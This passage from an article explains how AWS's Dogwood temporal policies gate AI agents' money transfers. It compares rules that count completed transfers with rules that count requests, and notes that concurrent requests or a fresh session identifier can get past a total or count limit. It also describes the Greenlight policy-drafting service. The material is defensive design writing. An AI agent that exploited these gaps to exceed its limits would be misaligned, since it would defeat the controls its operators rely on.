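| Step | Event | Rule about completed transfers | Rule about requests |
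|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval | – | – |
| 2 | transfer A requested | permit | permit |
| 3 | transfer B requested, A still running | **permit** | refuse |
| 4 | transfer A completed | – | – |
| 5 | transfer C requested | refuse | refuse |

The word "previous" keeps the current request from blocking itself. The stricter rule also has a drawback, since a transfer that fails after the gateway permits it still uses up the approval.

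AWS warned of the same problem when it released Dogwood, according to InfoQ. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the requests arrive, while a policy that adds up requests refuses the third. The two policies differ by one word, and a test that makes one call at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

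#### Limits on the history

The history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can start a new session with an empty history. This is safe for the approval rule, because the gateway refuses a transfer if the history contains no approval. But a new session also resets the count or total used to limit transfers, so AWS warns customers not to rely on such a limit against a determined caller.

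According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a policy engine can have up to 25 temporal policies, each with at most three temporal operators and time windows of up to 24 hours. A rule that an approval lasts a week would exceed the 24-hour limit. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the sessions in progress, because their histories may not match the new rules. Customers can first run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions.

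Customers also lose some assurance when a policy depends on history. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before, and its automated analysis tools depend on this. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar because these tools don't support temporal conditions. Software can in principle compare any two LTL formulas, but this isn't guaranteed once a product adds data, sums and time limits.

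AWS now offers more help with writing policies. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a service that entered preview in December 2026 and uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures and logs. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts, and the company can see which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. If the logs contained a permitted refund of exactly $500, this comparison would reveal the mistake in the refund policy.
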